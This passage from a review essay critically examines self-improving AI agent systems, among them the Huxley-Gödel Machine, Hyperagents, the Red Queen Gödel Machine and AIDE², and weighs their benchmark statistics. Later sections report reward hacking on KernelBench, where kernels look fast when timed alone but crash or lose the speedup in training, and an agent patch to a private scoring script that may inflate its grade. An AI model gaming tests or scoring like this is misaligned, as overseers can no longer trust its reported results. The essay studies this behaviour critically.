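Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its children pass 16 of 40, while agent B passes 10 of 20 and its children pass 26 of 40. Agent A has the better individual score, but its clade has passed only 47% of its tasks, compared with 60% for B's. To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(1 + passed, 1 + failed), using its clade's counts, and takes the agent with the highest draw. It would choose B over A about 93% of the time. Agents with few results have more variable draws, so they are still sometimes chosen. As the budget runs out, the system reduces this randomness.

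The clade score had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. These figures give more weight to agents with more results. When every agent counts equally, the correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, not far above the other systems' 0.41 and 0.44.

Wang and colleagues conclude that being good at tasks and being good at self-improvement are different abilities, but noise may explain part of the mismatch. A single agent's score comes from a limited number of tasks, and random error in that score lowers its correlation with anything else. A clade score pools more results, so it would predict better even if the two abilities were identical.

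The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time instead of running every new agent on a whole set of tasks. It adds an agent only when the number of test results, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of agents. A budget of 800 results therefore covers about 55 agents, compared with 13 if each were tested on 60 tasks. The system drops many of the 55 after a few failures.

With up to 800 evaluations per method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 50.0% before its run broke down after 360 evaluations. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, so it could be chance. The difference in computing time is clearer. On SWE-bench, the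 Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of the saving comes from running more steps in parallel.

A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain about two thirds as large.

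Darzi, Balija and He (2026) provide stronger evidence for this kind of loop in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. They ran a version of Huxley-Gödel selection 12 times in each of four settings and measured the results on hidden tasks. On Polyglot, the average score rose from 57.4% to 64.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 22.0% to 25.7% with GPT-4o. The gain with Claude is almost five times its standard error, but much smaller than the 30 points gained by the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which started from a cruder agent and an easier score to beat.

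Darzi and colleagues also recorded the best of 96 early edits, each at most two steps from the starting agent. With Sonnet 4.5, that edit scored 60.6%, so building on earlier edits for longer seems to add a few points. But the comparison favours the longer search, because the early edits used only about two thirds of its budget and the researchers chose the best one using just 16 tasks.

### Letting the editing procedure change

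In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and no agent could change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The rules for choosing parent agents and for scoring remain fixed.

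On Polyglot, this brought no visible advantage: the score on the full set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as before. The benefit appeared outside coding, where the old diagnostic instructions fitted badly. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, Hyperagents reached 71%, compared with 0% for the original Darwin Gödel Machine and 59% for a version whose instructions people had rewritten for the task. The difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant. The starting agent also scored 0%, but only because its answers were in the wrong format.

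The most important experiment tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving other agents. Meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot training each had 50 rounds to improve the task agent on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The meta agents themselves did not change during these rounds.

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain in accuracy |
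|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Transferred | 10 points |
| Transferred | Original | 62 points |
| Transferred | Transferred | 63 points |

The first and third rows start from the same task agent and have the same number of rounds, so comparing them is close to a swap test and gives direct evidence of a better improver. The transferred meta agents had added a record of scores across rounds and a memory for lessons learned. One hyperagent noted that its last change had made it accept 94% of papers, and it planned a correction.

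The size of the gain is misleading, though, because the original task agent again scored zero for using the wrong format. Much of the 62-point gain may come from fixing that fault, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 rounds. When hyperagents could edit both parts for 200 rounds, those with transferred experience started faster but reached 64%, not significantly higher than the 61% reached by those that started from scratch. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

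### Does a fixed test set a ceiling?

As in the speedrun, gains tend to be smaller when the starting score is higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine added 30 points to a score of 20%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine added 8 to a score of 53%. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists a 4.8-point gain, from 70.6% to 75.4%, for Live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools while it works. These systems used different models and sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

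In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) attribute such plateaus partly to the test. They write in a blog post about the system that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". In their long runs with fixed scoring, the candidates eventually looked about equally good, and the search stalled.

Their system adds evaluators that improve along with the agents. An evaluator is an AI agent, such as a code reviewer or a grader of proofs. It stays fixed for a period, so all agents face the same standard. At the end of the period, the system compares it with newer evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. A new evaluator takes over only if its accuracy on the anchor, estimated cautiously, is higher. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores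 from different evaluators are not comparable.

The anchor limits how much accuracy can be lost when an evaluator is replaced. If each evaluator's estimated accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, the one with the highest estimate can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one. For example, if the estimates are off by at most 3 points, the replacement can be at most 6 points less accurate.

Replacing the evaluator also means scoring old work again, so the periods between replacements double in length to limit the rescoring. In a run of 1,000 evaluations with replacements after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, rescoring adds at most 1,023 evaluations. Replacing the evaluator after every step could require about 500,000.

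The table compares the Red Queen system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine that uses hyperagents and fixed evaluation. DeepSWE is a newer benchmark of long software engineering tasks.

| Task and measure | Fixed evaluation | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, hidden tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, hidden tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers, accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
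| Proofs, average grade out of 7, shorter search | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Proofs, average grade out of 7, longer search | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The DeepSWE lead may be as small as two tasks. All the pass rates that the paper gives for the two evolved agents are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a hidden set of 28 tasks or a small multiple of that. The lead on papers is larger, and it remains when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with acceptance rates of 42% and 26%. But no human reviewed the papers, so the result shows only a preference among AI reviewers.

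The results on proofs are the weakest. The Red Queen prover's score of 4.33 has a standard error of 0.41, and a hand-built prover scored 4.07. The hand-built prover also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of proofs compared with 48.3%. One of the three graders came from the Red Queen system. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover scored 4.03, slightly below the hand-built prover's 4.08 but still above the 3.60 from fixed evaluation.

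A test can stop separating agents before they stop improving, even when their scores are well below perfect. Suppose one agent truly solves 50% of tasks and another 53%. On 60 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 9 points if their results are independent, so the worse agent will come out ahead more than a third of the time. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 2,200 tasks, or about $13,000 per agent at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks. A cheap AI reviewer can help by providing a second signal about each solution.

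However, a fixed test limits only what the loop can reliably select, not what an agent can do. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the base agent's score on Polyglot, which it had never seen. On DeepSWE, the search with fixed evaluation stalled at 75%, but this was not the benchmark's ceiling, since the Red Queen agent passed 82% of the same hidden tasks with the same model. The stalled search may have run out of good edits or failed to select them. The comparison also can't show whether replacing the reviewer was necessary, because the fixed-evaluation system had no reviewer in its coding runs. Testing a version with a reviewer that never changes would answer that question.

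The anchor is also a fixed test, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that it ties the evaluators to what the known answers can measure. They tried to get past this limit by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The earlier reviewers had accepted AI papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones, while the new reviewer treated the two about equally. The new reviewer was less accurate on the anchor than the more lenient reviewer from fixed evaluation, so it would have counted as worse if judged on the anchor alone.

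## AIDE²: a research agent that improves its own code

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, chooses agents by how well they do research, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine and most of its successors chose them by how well they solved programming tasks. Each agent gets working code, such as a program that trains a model, and has to raise the code's score through repeated attempts. In July 2026 Weco presented the system as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues published the full account in September, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

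### Two loops and two scores

In the inner loop, a research agent edits and tests code until it has spent a fixed budget, then returns the solution it considers best. The budget covers model calls and running the code. The tasks come from three fields: training machine learning models, solving contest-style optimisation problems, and improving other agents' harnesses. The agent sees only a public score while it works, and the system then scores its final solution on private data.

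The outer loop changes the research agent. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one. A version's grade is the average private score of the solutions it returns:

g(a) = (1/T) · Σ rₜ(xₜ).

Here T is the number of tasks, xₜ is the solution that agent a returns for task t, and rₜ is the private score for that task. Each version attempts every task several times, and the loop accepts a version only if its grade is the highest so far. All versions have the same budget, so none can raise its grade by using a larger one.

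The private scores are hidden from the inner agent, but the outer loop uses them to choose between versions, so they are visible scores at that level. Choosing this way guards against agents whose solutions fit only the public data. About a quarter of the graded versions that the loop rejected had beaten the best version on the public score. The loop can still choose a version that scored well by luck or because it suits these particular tasks.

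In the main run, the outer agent, AIDE-human, did all the rewriting. Weco's engineers had developed this research agent over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent it rewrote began as a stripped-down version of AIDE, the company's original research agent, and ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In the notation of the first section, X changed and the improver I stayed the same, so this was repeated rather than recursive improvement. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive because each accepted version becomes the code that the next round edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine went further, since its agents edited their own code.

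### Seven accepted changes in eight days

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

Seven new records is not many more than luck would produce. If the starting agent and all 99 proposals were equally good, about 4.2 proposals would set a new record on average, and at least seven would do so about 11% of the time. Proposals that crashed received no grade, which lowers the expected number slightly, to 4.0 with 80 graded versions, for example.

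Two further runs accepted two and four changes, bringing the total for the three runs to 13. If these two runs were as long as the first, luck alone would produce about 12.6 accepted changes across all three, so the count by itself is no evidence of improvement. The changes may still have helped. Many proposals made the agent clearly worse and would rarely set a record by luck, so the number of lucky records was probably below 12.6.

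The timing of the records is more informative, because records set by chance mostly come early in a run. In the last 75 proposals of the main run, chance alone would produce about 1.4 records on average, but the loop accepted five. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 1%, though the main run was the most successful of three.

The size of the rise also suggests some real improvement. If all 100 versions were equally good, grades would need a standard deviation of 0.030 for the best to beat the first by 0.075 on average. The paper treats differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, but it does not give a standard deviation. Part of the rise is still probably luck, because 0.778 was the highest of up to 100 grades. AIDE-human's 0.749 was not selected this way.

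### Four benchmarks from outside the run

Tests on other tasks are better evidence of improvement than the number of accepted changes, because a lucky grade does not carry over to tasks not used for selection. The researchers tested the starting agent, version 47 (the best of the first half of the run), version 85 (the final version) and AIDE-human on four benchmarks. On each benchmark, all four agents had the same model and the same limits.

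ALE-Bench scores agents with a contest performance rating, MLE-bench with a percentile on the human leaderboard, and FML-Bench with the share of the possible improvement they achieved. On WeatherBench 2, agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, and the score is the gain in forecast skill over the unmodified model. None of the tasks in the selection resembled the WeatherBench 2 task. The table gives averages with standard errors.

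| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 70.8 ± 0.7 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. On the first three, the difference was more than three times its standard error, so the run clearly produced a better research agent.

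The agent improved less in the second half of the run. Version 85 scored 77 points higher than version 47 on ALE-Bench, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Version 47 did slightly better on MLE-bench and WeatherBench 2, and the two were level on FML-Bench. All three differences are smaller than their standard errors.

Version 85 led AIDE-human by 279 points on ALE-Bench, but this is less impressive than it looks because AIDE-human was no better there than the stripped-down starting agent. Two years of human work had produced a clear advantage over the starting agent only on MLE-bench and FML-Bench, where version 85 led AIDE-human by 1.4 percentile points and 0.3 percentage points, both within the noise. There is stronger evidence that version 47 beat AIDE-human on MLE-bench, where it led by 2.2 percentile points, or about 2.6 standard errors.

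The starting agent was also weak on FML-Bench, scoring 15.0%, while a plain greedy agent reached 19.2% in the comparison described in the first section. Eight days of rewriting brought the agent up to the level of existing ones on this benchmark.

Each agent had only three runs on WeatherBench 2. Versions 47 and 85 found nearly the same solution in all six of their runs, while each of the other two agents found a comparable one at most once. If all four agents had been equally likely to find it, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But the benchmark is only one task, so the large gain may come from one habit that happens to suit this problem.

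The error bars understate the uncertainty about new tasks because they are too small to include the differences between tasks. They show how the agents' scores would vary if the same tasks were run again. The outside tests covered agents from only one run, the one with the most accepted changes, and agents from a typical run may be worse. Chen and colleagues, who audited 90 studies, record that AIDE² has a properly separate final test and a comparison on a matched budget, but no reruns of the loop with outside tests.

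The audit also records no null control, such as a loop that accepts proposals at random. The researchers did not have AIDE-human rewrite the starting agent 99 separate times without seeing any grades. Version 85 is good evidence that the search worked, but without these comparisons it does not show how much the grades contributed.

### Other models in the same harness

Version 85's advantage could depend on Gemini 3 Flash, the model used throughout the selection. The researchers therefore also ran the starting agent and version 85 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, raising the budget from $5 to $20 per run. Version 85 outscored the starting agent on ALE-Bench with all three models. Version 85 with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, compared with 1796 for the starting agent with Fable 5, a much more expensive model. The difference is just under two standard errors.

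Part of this is due to a defect in the starting agent, whose prompts grew until they no longer fit in the model's context window. This cut short 48 of its ALE-Bench runs at the larger budget. On MLE-bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the two versions scored within one standard error of each other. A strong model may depend less on its harness for such tasks.

### What changed in the code

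The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. Version 85 spreads its attempts over five strategies, which include cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and combinations of several methods. It usually picks a strategy with a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form chooses the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has used the strategy and N is the total number of steps. After 50 steps, a strategy used 20 times gets a bonus of 0.63, and one used 5 times gets 1.25. The agent therefore returns to neglected strategies now and then. In 30% of steps it picks a strategy at random instead, favouring those with the best results. Every five steps it also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy, in case the current one has run out of ideas.

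A second group of changes shortened the prompts. The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt, whereas version 85 includes a short summary instead. If at least 15% of recent solutions had bugs, it also includes up to three common error messages. By the end of a run, version 85's prompts were typically 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

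Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget covers more attempts. This improves efficiency on ALE-Bench, MLE-bench and WeatherBench 2, where money was the main limit. FML-Bench allowed every agent 100 steps, so spending less per prompt did not allow more attempts. Version 85 still beat the starting agent on FML-Bench, so extra attempts cannot explain all of its progress.

Like the speedrun agents, AIDE-human mostly combined known methods. Its rejected proposals included populations of solutions that exchange members, tournaments with a language model as judge, and majority votes over several answers. The loop never kept a voting method. According to the agent's own analyses, the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search.

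One accepted safeguard had no effect. It was meant to stop the agent from returning a solution with a lucky score, by subtracting a penalty that grows with the score's distance from the median score of the top solutions. If the top three scores are 90, 80 and 76, and the penalty is half the distance from the median, the adjusted scores are 85, 80 and 74, so the same solution still comes first. A penalty smaller than the distance can never move a score from above the median to below it, and if the penalty is also a constant fraction of the distance, the order never changes. When the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it did not change any of the agent's choices.

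The safeguard could survive because the loop accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, and other changes in the same rewrite may have raised the grade. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge they do not know which parts of version 85 matter. Removing the changes one at a time would help show which ones do.

Version 85 also contains a small patch that affects scoring. It stops the private scoring script for one task from crashing on every test case when a single case fails. The researchers point out that the system repaired this fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch may have raised the grade without any better solutions, because a partly working program that used to score nothing would now earn some marks. If there were 20 tasks and the patch lifted one score from 0 to 0.5, the grade would rise by 0.025, a third of the total gain. The outside benchmarks do not have this problem, which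 is another reason to trust them more than the grade.

### Did reward hacking fall?

The researchers also measured reward hacking on KernelBench, which had no counterpart among the selection tasks. Each of the 38 test cases pairs a kernel with one of three networks that use it in training. A case counts as reward hacking if the kernel is more than 1.02 times as fast as the original when timed alone, but in training either crashes or keeps less than half of that speedup.

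| Agent | Share of cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 of 38 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 15 of 38 |
| Version 85 | 32% | 12 of 38 |
| AIDE-human | 39% | 15 of 38 |

The fall from 55% to 32% represents nine of the 38 cases. If the cases are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points and a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 45 points, so a real decline is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison could be more precise than this because all agents faced the same cases. But many cases share a network, so they contain less information than 38 unrelated ones.

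This test cannot distinguish version 85 from AIDE-human, because they differ by three cases, or about 8 points, and the standard error is again 11 points. Weco's first report in July gave different figures for the decline, from 63% to 34%, according to the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026). The starting agent's rate differs by 8 points between the two reports, as much as version 85's lead over AIDE-human.

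The measure has the same two weaknesses as in the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, from the same company. It can count a sound kernel as reward hacking if the kernel takes little of the training time, and the rate would fall if an agent simply produced fewer kernels with a visible speedup.

If the decline is real, the new prompts are one possible cause. Version 85 tells the model in every request for code that private data will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Selection may have favoured such instructions, because agents whose solutions did well only on public data got poor grades. The paper calls the decline emergent because the grade never measured reward hacking, but the grade did reward good performance on private data, which is closely related to avoiding reward hacking.

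### Is the improved agent a better improver?

The main run did not show whether an improved agent would also be better at rewriting agents. Srikanth and colleagues examined this with an "ignition test", a version of the swap test from the first section. Version 47 replaced AIDE-human in the outer loop for three runs, and AIDE-human kept that role in three others. All six runs started with version 47 as the agent to be improved and lasted 50 steps.

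The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with AIDE-human. Version 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human. The researchers consider the result inconclusive as to which agent is the better improver.

Three runs per agent are too few to detect a realistic difference. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.008, four times the difference the researchers found. With that much variation, the test would need about 16 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.01, which is close to the gain from a typical accepted change in the main run (about 0.011). Each run would take about four days at the main run's pace.

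More runs might not be enough, because the final grades may be close to a ceiling. The main run also continued from version 47 for another 52 steps, with AIDE-human as the improver, and ended at 0.778. If Gemini 3 Flash cannot get much beyond 0.78 on these tasks with this budget, a better improver would reach the same grade as a worse one, but sooner. Speed would then be the better measure, and version 47 was faster on average. But with only three runs on each side, one unusually fast or slow run could produce that difference.

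The final grades are also the highest of many noisy ones, and the researchers did not evaluate the six final agents on outside benchmarks. The test does make a large loss of ability unlikely. Version 47 was selected for research tasks with a small budget, yet it ran an outer loop about as well as the agent that created it.

### Weco's interest and outside checks

The paper's five authors all work for Weco, which sells this kind of agent. Weco says its product uses the AIDE algorithm to rewrite customers' code until a chosen score improves. It also offers *AIDE ML*, an open-source version of the original agent, and directs people who want to use it in production to the company's platform. Weco therefore benefits if AIDE² looks impressive, and it chose the selection tasks, the outside benchmarks and the human-built agent used for comparison.

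The paper's claims are more careful than some of the coverage. The Innermost Loop wrote that the system beat two years of hand-tuning in a hundredth of the time. That comparison leaves out the human work the system relied on, because AIDE-human, the product of those two years, produced every rewrite in the main run. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) points out that Weco claims only the first level of its own scale of self-improvement and that the second and third remain unproven.

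No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. A November survey, *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), lists the eight-day run among documented results but relies on Weco's paper for it. The survey leaves open whether such gains can keep compounding. The most useful replication would repeat the whole loop several times and test every final agent on outside benchmarks, since the number of accepted changes varied widely across the three runs so far.
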